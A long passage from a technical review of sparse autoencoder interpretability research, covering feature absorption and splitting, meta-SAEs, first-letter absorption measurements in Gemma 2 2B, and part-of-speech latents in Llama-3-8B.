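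Leask and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, at widths of 16,384 and 32,768, and found that the best threshold was 0.4. The same arithmetic gives 0.4 if other latents in the smaller SAE supply about 40% of the word's own direction. That is plausible in a dictionary twenty times as wide as the smallest GPT-2 one, but nobody seems to have checked it.

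### Seven days

The days of the week are a cleaner example than plural nouns because there are only seven. Bussmann and Leask report that one weekday latent at width 768 splits into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on at width 49,152, though some latents at the larger width still fire on several days. The old weekday latent's direction is close to the mean of the single-day directions. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* describes similar splitting for months and calendar years in the same SAEs.

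A general latent may persist through some increases in dictionary size. Neuronpedia, a public website that shows what activates each latent, lists one labelled "dates of the week" at width 1,536 and another labelled "days of the week" at width 12,288. A language model wrote both labels from examples where the latents fired, so they don't show whether the latent at 12,288 still fires on all seven days.

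Neuronpedia also has a latent labelled "the plural form of nouns" in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model. So a latent that looks like a general plural detector can exist at that width, but its recall is unknown.

### An SAE for the dictionary itself

If specific latents contain general directions, it should be possible to recover those directions. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, one per latent, instead of on a model's activations. They trained a BatchTopK meta-SAE with 2,304 "meta-latents" on the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. About four meta-latents are active for each original latent.

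A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test such breakdowns, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some breakdowns look odd, such as the one for the Android operating system, which includes a meta-latent for Californian cities.

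A meta-SAE could reconstruct the decoder direction $(p + w)/\sqrt{2}$ of the "dogs" latent that has fully absorbed the plural by using one meta-latent along $p$ and another for the rest. The meta-latent along $p$ would also help reconstruct the latent of every other plural word that had absorbed the plural, so it would be worth including even in a small meta-dictionary. It would stay off for a "children" latent that contained only the word. A meta-SAE could therefore show which word latents contain a copy of the category. Its training counts each latent once, however rarely that latent fires, which gives extra weight to categories with many members.

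The examples in Leask and colleagues' paper include spelling, but none concerns number or tense. Another meta-SAE, trained on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together, gives better grammatical examples. At width 24,576, one latent fires on the word "talk" and has a single active meta-latent, for speaking. At 49,152, seven latents replace it, and most combine the speaking meta-latent with others. The latent for "talk" as a noun adds a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns. The latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence adds one for imperatives, and the latent for "talking" in phrases like "talking point" adds one for verbs used as adjectives.

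Here latents for a single word do seem to contain grammatical categories. The evidence is modest, since people named the meta-latents from examples and didn't check them against grammatical labels. The training data also included the broad latents of the small SAEs, which makes broad meta-latents more likely. For this to be absorption, a general "imperative" latent would also have to fail to activate on "talk".

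### No canonical dictionary

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides further). They argue that SAEs do not provide such a set, because the novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete and the meta-SAEs show that the latents of large ones are not atomic. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 units. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained its encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So a large dictionary's latents look like combinations of a small dictionary's latents.

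They also tested whether one width worked best in practice. On eight labelled datasets, including the sentiment of product reviews and the language of a text, they trained probes on one latent at a time, and accuracy neither rose nor fell consistently with width. In another test, they ablated up to 50 latents to disrupt the probe for one concept without disturbing the probes for others. Scores generally fell as the dictionary grew, though not at every step. Splitting would produce this pattern, because 50 narrow latents cover less of a broad concept than 50 broad ones. They advise trying several widths and choosing by task. They studied only two models and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

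The argument against atomicity is weaker than the one against completeness. A meta-SAE can break down any set of similar directions, because using shared directions reduces its reconstruction error whether or not the language model uses them as units. It also has its own sparsity limit, so its meta-latents may be combinations too. The Einstein result shows that the dictionary can be described more concisely, but the model might still use "Einstein" as a single unit.

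### Blurred or broken up

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of very specific features, which the model packs close together. On this view, one latent in a small dictionary has to cover several of these features, so it misses real differences between them. Till argued the opposite in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, where the general feature is real and a large dictionary splits it to reduce the number of active latents.

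Bricken and colleagues support the blurring reading with an argument about prediction. If a model represented "the" and "physics" as separate features, their effects on the next word's scores would add up, raising the scores of words that follow "the" and of words that occur in physics. A single feature for "the" in physics can make sharper predictions. They concede that the L1 penalty may also push the dictionary too far towards specific latents. The prediction argument is strongest for the single-layer model they studied, because in a deeper model later layers can combine "the" and "physics", so an early layer can keep them separate.

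For number, the prediction argument has less force. "Dogs", "children" and "qubits" all call for "are" instead of "is", so agreement gives the model no reason to represent the plural differently for each. A plural noun also affects which verbs and topics come next, however, and there the specific word matters. The two readings lead to different expectations for "plural noun":

| | Small dictionaries blur | Large dictionaries break up |
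|---|---|---|
| What "dogs" and "tables" share | Directions that lie close together | One plural direction, plus a separate direction for each word |
| Effect of removing the general direction | Varies from noun to noun | The same loss of "plural" for every noun |
| A rare word such as "qubits" | May sit off the general direction | Has the same plural direction as "dogs" |
| A looser limit on active latents | Specific latents remain | The general latent can return |

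A case from GPT-2 small supports the break-up reading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Makelov and colleagues of sentences with two names, where the model must work out who receives something. One property, which concerns the order of the names, has only two values, yet at least ten SAE latents shared it. These latents fired on small sets of sentences that barely overlapped and had no recognizable theme. It seems unlikely that the model needs ten units for a two-way choice. The survey also warns against assuming that the features that generated the data are the ones the model uses. A dictionary without a "plural noun" latent may accurately describe a model that has no such unit.

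A general latent's disappearance is poor evidence that the model lacks the category, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a reason. In its analysis, a dictionary is stable at its best solution when the other latents can still take their full range of values after one is switched off. Separate latents for "plural noun" and "dogs" fail this condition, because "dogs" can never be on while "plural noun" is off. After absorption they meet it, because the general latent is off whenever "dogs" fires.

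The effect of the sparsity limit is also unclear. Peng and colleagues saw general latents return when they allowed more active latents, but Chanin and colleagues concluded from their spelling test that changing width or sparsity does not remove absorption. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a small experiment on networks with 64 hidden neurons that learned three simple tasks, so the number of meaningful features was bounded. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the hidden size. With a weaker penalty of 0.01, it kept rising, which the paper attributes to splitting.

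### Why similar directions settle nothing

Both readings predict that narrow latents will be similar to one another and to the broad latent they replace. Suppose a hundred plural-noun latents all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other. Each could combine a shared plural direction with an equally strong direction of its own, or the model could have a hundred distinct units that happen to be that similar. The angles are the same in both cases, so measuring them can't distinguish the two.

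The broad latent does not help much either. If it is a blur, it should lie near the mean of the narrow directions. With a hundred of them, its similarity to each would be

$$\sqrt{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 0.711.$$

If the latent is a real shared direction, the similarity would be 0.707. For the seven days, the same calculation gives 0.756 if the latent is the mean of the days and 0.707 if it is a shared direction. The difference shrinks further if the parts specific to each day roughly cancel, as they would if the days were spaced around a circle. We would therefore expect a weekday latent near the mean of the days under either reading.

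Matching latents by activation can't show whether a broad latent averages its narrow replacements or detects something they share, because it fires wherever they do in either case. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the dictionary. For example, a researcher could train a probe for plurals on some nouns and test it on others, or alter the plural direction and check whether the model's verb form changes equally for "dogs" and for "qubits".

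## A test with known answers: first letters of words

Spelling provides outside evidence without anyone having to annotate text. A token's first letter can be read from the token itself, so if a "starts with S" latent does not activate on a word that starts with S, that is a definite miss. The model receives each token as an index into a vocabulary list, not as letters, so any information it has about spelling comes from patterns in its training text. Chanin and colleagues therefore first checked that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, could do the task. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it named the first letter accurately for both short and long tokens, although its accuracy at spelling out whole tokens fell as the tokens got longer.

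A word also has the same first letter in every sentence. "Short" always begins with S, so "starts with S" is a parent of the feature for "short" in the strict sense that the proof of absorption assumes.

### Prompts, probes and dictionaries

Each prompt has a few completed lines, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues took the activation vector at the word "dog", where the model's information about the word should be, rather than at the end of the prompt. They used only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and ran every test on the other 20%.

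Chanin and colleagues used more than 200 Gemma Scope SAEs, all JumpReLU autoencoders for one model. These have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and cover every layer and a wide range of L0. The researchers also trained their own SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. These SAEs had an L0 of 25 to 110 and explained 74% to 89% of the variance in the activations.

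For each letter, the chosen latent was the one whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. One or two latents usually stood out, and a k-sparse probe with $k = 1$ picked nearly the same ones. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probe's F1 score. The letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. The mean F1 was best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and of 50 to 100 in later layers. The best L0 also differed by letter, and for rare letters such as "z" it was the lowest available.

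Only the probe learned from letter labels, so the comparison with the SAE could seem unfair. Chanin and colleagues reply that a latent is interpretable only if it behaves as its examples would lead a reader to expect, and these latents look like letter detectors. It is more informative to ask which words the latents miss.

### The latent that skips "short"

Latent 6510 belongs to a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59. Its F1 score for detecting words that start with S is 0.81, and its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the "starts with S" probe. In a prompt containing "snake", "soggy", "steam", "short", "soccer" and "sax", it fires on all of these words except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is in the vector.

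Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and its examples are all variants of that word, such as "SHORT". Its cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, but it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on the other words. It therefore adds roughly as much along the "starts with S" probe direction as latent 6510 would have (about 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 for every 0.52).

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses that component by ablating latents. They inserted the SAE into the model and added back its reconstruction error, so that the output stayed the same until they set a latent to zero. They measured the model's score for the right letter minus its average score for the other 25. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this difference by about 6, while every other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they repeated this after removing the probe direction from latent 1085,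 the effect disappeared. So the model's answer for "short" depends on the small part of this latent that points along "starts with S", not on the rest of it.

The similarity of 0.12 is far below the 0.71 in the "dogs" arithmetic, where the word and the category had equal strength. Only 1.4% of the latent's squared length lies along the probe (0.12² ≈ 0.014). Chanin and colleagues found similarities between 0.05 and 0.15 for most absorbing latents, so these latents consist almost entirely of the word. If grammatical categories behave the same way, comparing decoder directions between a small and a large SAE would class such latents as novel, and a meta-SAE could easily omit the category. The lack of a meta-latent for the category would therefore be weak evidence that a word latent contains no grammar.

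### Counting splits

Chanin and colleagues measured splitting for each letter as follows.

1. Train a linear probe on the activations of all the latents, with an L1 penalty on its weights, and rank the latents by weight.
2. Train a probe on the top latent alone, then on the top two, and so on up to 15, and record the F1 score each time.
3. Count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

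The letter L splits clearly in a layer 0 SAE. Latent 7112 fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on words starting with a capital "L". Adding the second latent to the probe raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, a single latent did as well as several. The 0.03 cutoff is the middle of the range from 0.01 to 0.05, where Chanin and colleagues found that any value works. By this measure, letters split more often in sparser SAEs.

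### Counting absorbed words

The absorption measure starts from the latents that the splitting measure finds. Otherwise, it would count every word with a capital "L" as a miss by the lowercase latent.

1. Take the $k$ latents into which the letter has split. Often there is just one.
2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fire. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
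3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much ablating each latent would change the letter score.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 S-words, the "starts with S" latent misses 150 of them, and 60 of the 150 pass the test in the fourth step. The absorption rate is then 6%. The other 90 misses lower the latent's recall but don't count as absorption.

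Ablating thousands of latents one at a time for every token would be slow, so Chanin and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method estimates the effect of removing a latent by adding up the score's sensitivity to it at steps between zero and the latent's actual activation.

About one random direction in nine would pass the cosine threshold of 0.025 by chance. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, and the cosine similarity between two random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.021. Chanin and colleagues describe the threshold as a quick filter that saves running the slower test, and most of the evidence comes from the required lead of 1.0 in the ablation. They consider any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 reasonable. Comparing the right letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter, instead of the average wrong letter, gave a nearly identical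 curve.

### Wider dictionaries, lower L0

Chanin and colleagues plot absorption rates for layers 0 to 17. Averaged over letters, the rates reach roughly a third, and they are higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They follow no obvious pattern from layer to layer, and the letters with the highest rates vary widely between SAEs.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, found the same two effects with an adapted version of the measure. They trained SAEs of seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs, and it fell as L0 rose. As width grew, the reconstructions also became more accurate, and a language model's descriptions of individual latents better predicted when they fire. Someone who chose a dictionary by those two usual scores would therefore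 choose the wide one and get more absorption. Part of the width effect may come from training, because every SAE saw the same amount of text and the wider ones may have needed more.

Some of the drop in absorption at high L0 may come from latents that fire too readily, and not from a clean "starts with S" latent. The absorption rate counts only misses, so a latent that fired on every token would have a rate of zero. Letter latents at high L0 have high recall and low precision, which leaves few misses that could count as absorption. This would also fit the F1 scores, which fall once L0 passes 50 or 100 even though absorption keeps falling.

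Chanin and colleagues also tried changing the letter that the model names. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and set the latent for a random other letter to its average activation on words that begin with that letter. Over layers 0 to 9, this worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. In the best SAEs, the new letter often replaced the old one, but the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off the "starts with S" latent has no effect on words where it was already off.

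By the arithmetic of absorption, common words should lose their category first, but the evidence from spelling is only anecdotal. In the comments on the post announcing Chanin and colleagues' results, one reader noted that most absorbing latents correspond to common words such as "and". Joseph Bloom, a co-author, agreed that frequency probably matters a lot, but he had also seen rarer tokens absorbed, such as a translation of a common word. An absorbing latent can also respond to more than one word. One latent fired on "assistance" and weakly on "help", and it had absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H".

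### Layer 17 and the missing cases

The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. The model answers at the end of the prompt, so its attention heads have to copy the letter from the word's position to the final one. Chanin and colleagues traced how activations at each position affect the answer and found that this copying happens at around layer 18. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter. They think absorption continues in later layers.

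The rate is probably an underestimate, even in the early layers. A word counts as absorbed only if the letter latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates the ablation effect. The measure therefore misses words whose first-letter information is split between two absorbing latents. It also misses words on which the letter latent still fires weakly, as in the partial absorption seen in the artificial data.

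An alternative is to drop the ablation and ask how much of the letter each latent writes into the reconstruction. Let $u$ be the probe direction. Latent $l$, with activation $z_l$ and decoder direction $d_l$, supplies the share

$$\frac{z_l\,(d_l \cdot u)}{x \cdot u}$$

of the vector's component along $u$. Chanin and colleagues suggest counting a latent as absorbing if its share exceeds a threshold, adding the shares of several latents if necessary, and allowing the main latent a small share of its own. *SAEBench* uses a version of this, which works at every layer and is faster to compute. Its threshold is a share of 0.4, according to the settings listed in *AbsTopK* (2025). It also gives an absorption fraction, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes as a way to detect partial absorption. The disadvantage is that a share of the reconstruction doesn't prove that the model uses that component,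 which the ablation on "short" did.

The strict and lenient counts can differ widely. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports both for first letters. For a published SAE on Mistral-7B, a larger open model, main latents fell below the threshold while another latent carried the letter in 17.0% of cases, but the mean absorption fraction was 66.1%. For a BatchTopK SAE on GPT-2 small, the figures were 21.4% and 25.3%. The size of the underestimate therefore depends heavily on the SAE, and a single correction factor would not work.

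### From first letters to plural nouns

A reader of the post worried that spelling might be an unusual case. Chanin and colleagues replied that they expect absorption wherever a frequent feature occurs together with rarer ones. For example, they expect that a "noun" latent would not fire on words like "dogs" and "cats" that have their own latents, though they said experiments would have to confirm this. Applying their measure to "plural noun" would require more than new labels.

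The most obvious problem is the labels. A token's letters are fixed, but its grammatical category depends on the sentence. The ending "-s" marks a plural on "dogs" and a singular verb on "runs", and "houses" can be either. A word list isn't enough to label these cases, so the probe has to learn from running text that people have annotated. This complicates the split between training and test data. An 80/20 split of a vocabulary list guarantees that every test word is new to the probe, but the same split of running text puts "dogs" on both sides, so a probe can score well by memorising common plurals. Whole words have to be held out of training, including irregular ones like "children".

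The choice of negative examples also matters. If the probe is trained to separate plural nouns from all other tokens, its direction will mix "noun" with "plural". A latent for "dog" that fires on both singular and plural would then have a positive similarity with the probe just because it represents a noun, and the measure might count it as having absorbed the plural. Training the probe to separate plural from singular nouns avoids this. The probe also needs verbs such as "runs" among its negative examples, or it may learn to detect the "-s" ending.

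The same mistake can happen with latents. Suppose the SAE has a latent for words that end in "s". It fires on "dogs" and "tables", so it might be the best single detector of plural nouns, but it never fires on "children". If the latent for "children" contains the plural direction, the measure will count this as absorption from the main latent. But the main latent represented an ending, and there was no "plural noun" latent to absorb from. Checking whether the main latent fires on "runs" and "glass" would expose the mistake.

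A subtler error is that the measure can mistake a clean split by word for absorption. Suppose the plural has split into a hundred latents, each of which fires on a different 1% of plural nouns and on nothing else. The best latent alone has an F1 score of about 0.02, and adding a second raises it by slightly less than 0.02. That is below the 0.03 cutoff, so the measure detects no split. (If the shares are equal, this happens with 64 or more latents.) The measure then treats the best latent, perhaps the one for "people", as the main detector of plurals. Because that latent misses 99% of plural nouns and other latents supply the plural in those cases, the measured absorption rate is close to 99%.

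*Tree SAE* (2026) uses a rule that would prevent this. It counts a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. A latent with perfect precision needs a recall above 25% to pass. The rule would throw out the latent for "people", but it would also throw out a real "plural noun" latent that had lost the thousand most common nouns. Under the earlier Zipf assumption, such a latent keeps only 24% of plural tokens. The count would therefore miss the worst cases of absorption. It would be safer to report the absorption rate along with the best latent's recall, computed once over distinct nouns and once over occurrences in text.

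The ablation needs a prompt whose continuation depends on grammatical number, and verb agreement is the natural choice. After "The dogs", one can compare the scores of "are" and "is". The article should be "the", because "these" would still mark the plural after the ablation. The lead of 1.0 would need recalibrating, since it comes from a score that compares one letter with the average of 25 others.

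Agreement has one advantage over spelling. In "The dogs", the model predicts the verb at the position of "dogs" itself, so the information about number doesn't have to move to another token. Ablation could therefore work in much later layers than it does for first letters. But late vectors mainly serve to predict the next word, so a latent that looks like "plural noun" at layer 20 might instead represent "a plural verb comes next".

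A "houses" latent that has absorbed the plural direction can also wrongly add it when "houses" is a verb. One could detect this error by checking whether the SAE's reconstructions of verbs contain more of the plural direction than the original vectors do. The first-letter measure doesn't need this check because "short" always starts with S.

A smaller model might be enough for the test, but Karvonen and colleagues got substantially different absorption results on Pythia-160M than on Gemma 2 2B, and they suspect that small models represent concepts such as spelling only weakly. Grammatical number seems to be easier for small models, since Solinsky and Pakhomov could change the verb's form by altering latents in the even smaller Pythia-70m.

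Dalili and Mahdavi moved closer to grammar by applying the measure to ten families of words (weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals) as they occur naturally in running text. None of the families is grammatical, and for most of them, unlike for plural nouns, the word alone nearly decides membership. On GPT-2 small, the BatchTopK SAE had a mean absorption fraction of 55.2% for these families and 25.3% for first letters. A TopK SAE had a mean of 52.7% for the families, but the standard deviation was 18 percentage points across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a comparison based on single SAEs would be unreliable.

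On these figures, absorption looks mild for spelling and may be more severe for categories of meaning. But the higher rate may not apply to grammatical number. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that dictionaries split families like weekdays partly because their members are arranged in several dimensions, with the days in a ring, which no single direction can capture. Number in English has only two values, singular and plural. If the plural is close to a single direction, that cause of splitting should be weak, and the main pressure on a "plural noun" latent would come from sparsity, as it does for first letters.

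## Part-of-speech labels: how many latents cover a noun or a verb

Bondielli and colleagues counted how many latents it takes to cover a category such as "noun", using the hand-made part-of-speech labels in the GUM treebank. GUM contains 14,353 sentences and 252,284 tokens of academic writing, blogs, legal texts, news and other genres. Each token has one of 17 tags from Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. The tags don't distinguish number or tense, so "dog" and "dogs" are both nouns, and "walk" and "walked" are both verbs. The study is therefore direct evidence about "noun", the parent of "plural noun", but only indirect evidence about "plural noun" itself.

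The activation vectors came from layer 30 of Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, close to the output. A public SAE with 131,072 latents (32 for each of the 4,096 numbers in a vector) turned each vector into a short list of active latents.

### From tags to sets of latents

For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues went through three steps on the training part of the corpus, about 177,000 tokens.

1. Train a linear probe to separate the tokens with that tag from all others, using the activations of all the latents as input. An L1 penalty pushes most of the probe's weights to zero.
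2. Take the latents with positive weights, whose activity counts as evidence for the tag, and rank them from the largest weight down.
3. Go down the list until the latents so far reach a coverage of 95%, meaning that at least one of them fires on 95% of the tag's tokens.

The number of latents at that point is the size of the tag's set. This method counts latents by how many tokens they cover, whereas the k-sparse probes in the spelling test counted them by how much each one improved a classifier.

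Together, the sets contain only 498 different latents, or 0.4% of the dictionary, and 12% of these latents are in the sets of more than one tag. Each set size below is the number of latents with a non-zero weight for that tag multiplied by the percentage of them in the set. The appendix gives both figures.

| Tag | Training tokens | Latents with non-zero weight | Latents in the set | Coverage on unseen text |
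|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 29,289 | 10,043 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Verb | 18,642 | 7,404 | 52 | 95.2% |
| Adjective | 11,489 | 8,877 | 81 | 94.4% |
| Adverb | 8,556 | 5,218 | 72 | 96.0% |
| Proper noun | 10,144 | 5,252 | 60 | 97.3% |
| Pronoun | 15,197 | 2,623 | 20 | 97.0% |
| Preposition | 16,655 | 6,511 | 16 | 98.1% |
| Determiner | 14,307 | 2,647 | 11 | 97.7% |
| Coordinating conjunction | 5,854 | 645 | 4 | 97.6% |

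Open classes such as nouns and verbs, which readily gain new words, average 56 latents each, and closed classes such as determiners average 15. The sets cover nearly the same share of tokens in the part of GUM that Bondielli and colleagues held out for testing as in the training text, so they are not specific to it. Coverage is lowest for the rarest tags, such as the leftover tag "X", whose 82 latents cover only 73% of its held-out tokens.

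The probes also differ in how concentrated their weights are. For determiners, one latent has a weight of about 5.5, far above the rest. Another latent is similarly dominant for coordinating conjunctions, with a weight of about 4.3. The top latent for verbs has a weight of about 2.2. For adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns, no latent exceeds 0.8, so this dictionary does not seem to have a single "adjective latent".

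### Does the probe know the category or the word?

A probe that used SAE latents to choose among all 17 tags had an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.78. Macro F1 is the plain average of the tags' F1 scores, so a rare tag counts as much as nouns do. A probe on the raw vectors at layer 30 reached 0.92 and 0.84. The SAE probe used about an eighth as many inputs, apparently the 498 selected latents compared with the 4,096 numbers in a vector. The selected latents therefore lack some grammatical information, though not much.

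To check that the selection mattered, Bondielli and colleagues replaced some or all of the 498 latents with randomly chosen ones. Cross-validation accuracy fell from 0.87 with the full set to 0.69 with half of it and 0.24 with none. Random latents are a weak baseline, because most latents in a large dictionary fire rarely and a random handful will be inactive on most tokens.

To test whether the probe had simply memorised words, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random tag and kept it fixed throughout, so that "dog" might always count as a conjunction. A probe that relied only on word identity would fit these labels as well as the real ones. The control probe reached 0.54 accuracy and 0.42 macro F1, 34 and 36 points below the real probe. The researchers conclude that lexical identity plays a minor role.

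The study's own baseline at layer 0 makes that conclusion look too strong. A probe on the model's embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before any context is added, scored 0.88 and 0.78, the same as the SAE probe. Such a probe has access only to the word's identity (or, for a word split into several pieces, the identity of its leftmost piece). The two results are compatible if the embeddings of most nouns already share a direction, because a linear probe can then learn real tags much more easily than random ones. But in that case the score reflects the tag a word usually has, and it doesn't show that the latents track the word's role in its sentence. Testing for that would require words like "houses" and "drink", which can be nouns or verbs. The study doesn't score these words separately, but it reports that verb latents also fire on nouns in pairs such as "to drink" and "the drink".

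### Other sets fire too

The study measures false alarms separately. For each pair of tags, $M_{c,c'}$ is the share of tokens with tag $c$ on which some latent from the set for $c'$ fires. The distinctiveness of a tag is

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}.$$

The mean over the tags is 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If all the sets fired equally often on everything, the mean would be 1/17, or about 0.06.

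That is well above chance, but the sets still overlap a lot. A tag's own set fires on about 95% of its tokens, so a score of 0.27 implies that around 3.5 sets fire on a typical token, the right one and two or three others. The total is about 2.8 for nouns, which score 0.34, and about ten for interjections, which score 0.09. Bondielli and colleagues describe a score of 1 as meaning that a set fires only on its own tag's tokens. The formula as written would instead give 1 when no other set fires on those tokens, so it doesn't directly measure the precision of, say, the noun set.

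A small controlled experiment does measure precision, using 160 nouns for things like mammals, flowers and vehicles, and 20 common verbs, in sentences like "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk". The researchers treated each tag's set of latents as a detector for that tag. Average recall was 0.94 and average precision was 0.19, so about five detectors fired on each word. Some false alarms come from latents that respond to the first token of a sentence, whatever it is. When the researchers put "1." in front of "I see a cute cat", the activity that had seemed to mark "I" as a pronoun moved to the "1".

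Other overlaps have a grammatical reason. Words such as "after" and "since" are prepositions in some sentences and subordinating conjunctions in others, and the latents for the two tags fire together. Adjective latents often fire on nouns, which adjectives modify. In the controlled sentences, some adjective latents were active even without an adjective, and adding one, as in "There is a loyal dog", activated more. The layer's closeness to the output may also contribute, since a latent that fires on "the" at layer 30 might represent an upcoming adjective or noun. A test that uses the current word's tag would then count this activity as a false alarm.

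### Why 11 determiner latents may be less abstract than 34 noun latents

Bondielli and colleagues interpret the number of latents covering a class mainly as a measure of how many word forms the class has, and they warn against reading the table as a scale of abstraction. Determiners rank near the top because few latents cover them, but English has only a handful of common determiners. A small group of latents, each for one word form, can therefore cover the whole class without representing "determiner" as a category. In the controlled sentences where the determiner is always "the", the determiner latents behaved identically every time. They varied only in sentences that involved "a", "an" or a bare plural.

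By the same reasoning, the noun set is better evidence of broad latents, because single-word latents could not produce it. If English again has 10,000 nouns whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, latents for the 34 most common would cover 42% of noun tokens, far short of 95%. In controlled sentences with the four-word frame "I see the dog", overall recall was 0.984. Even if every miss was a noun, the noun set must have fired on about 94% of the noun tokens, which came from 160 different words in singular and plural forms. So some of the 34 latents must fire on many different nouns.

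Lexical variety doesn't account for all of the differences in size, however. Nouns are normally the largest class of English words, but the noun set is smaller than the sets for verbs, adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns. The sizes also change from layer to layer on identical text. The preposition set has 71 latents at layer 2, 35 at layer 15 and 16 at layer 30, while the noun set has 12, 38 and 34. The total hardly changes (530, 501 and 498).

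The 12 noun latents at layer 2 also show that a small set may not be specific to its label. Mean distinctiveness at that layer is only 0.15, so roughly six sets fire on each token. A few latents that fire on a large share of all text would be enough to cover nouns.

### What the count cannot separate

The size of a set depends partly on the method. An L1 penalty favours a few useful latents over many redundant ones. If a general "noun" latent and a "dog" latent both fire on "dog", the penalty discourages giving weight to the "dog" latent, so the set can leave out latents for individual nouns. The ranking also depends on the scale of activations, because a latent with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Reaching the 95% threshold also takes many latents for the last few cases. When the researchers lowered the threshold until they had a third as many latents, the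 classifier lost only about 5 points.

Coverage also doesn't distinguish a clean split from a general latent with gaps. The 34 latents in the noun set could each cover one kind of noun, such as animals, tools or institutions, with no general latent among them. The set could also be one general latent with gaps and 33 latents for common words. Under the same Zipf assumption, a "noun" latent that fails to fire on the 54 most common nouns would have a recall of 53%, and adding a latent for each of the 33 most common nouns would bring coverage to 95%. The published counts neither rule this out nor favour it over a clean split by meaning.

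The 10,043 latents with a non-zero weight for nouns don't distinguish splitting from absorption either. Absorption could produce a large count, because a probe would need many word latents to cover the thousands of nouns that a general latent misses. But the count also includes negative weights, which mark evidence against "noun", and a probe with 130,000 inputs can pick up many chance associations. To distinguish the two, one would have to count the distinct nouns on which each of the 34 latents fires, then check whether the latents for missed words contain the noun direction.

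Bondielli and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical categories are spread over groups of latents is sound for this dictionary. The study has no narrower dictionary for comparison, so it can't show that the spread resulted from growth, and a single latent for nouns may not have existed at any width.

### Categories broader than any tag

Some latents seem to follow grammatical distinctions coarser than the 17 tags. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Researchers have often suspected that these dense latents are a by-product of training. The part-of-speech test used about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, an older hand-tagged collection of American English, and merged related tags, such as those for singular and plural nouns.

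They measured how well a token's tag predicts whether a latent fires, the reverse of what a probe usually does. They scored this by AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Tags such as "verb" predicted poorly on their own. The best predictor was a pooled category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), which reached about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. An AUC of 0.8 would result, for example, if 80% of the tokens that activate a latent were meaningful words and 80% of the tokens that don't activate it were not.

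The dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one pair at layer 2, one latent fires on words heavy in meaning, and the other fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". Since latent activations can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along one line.

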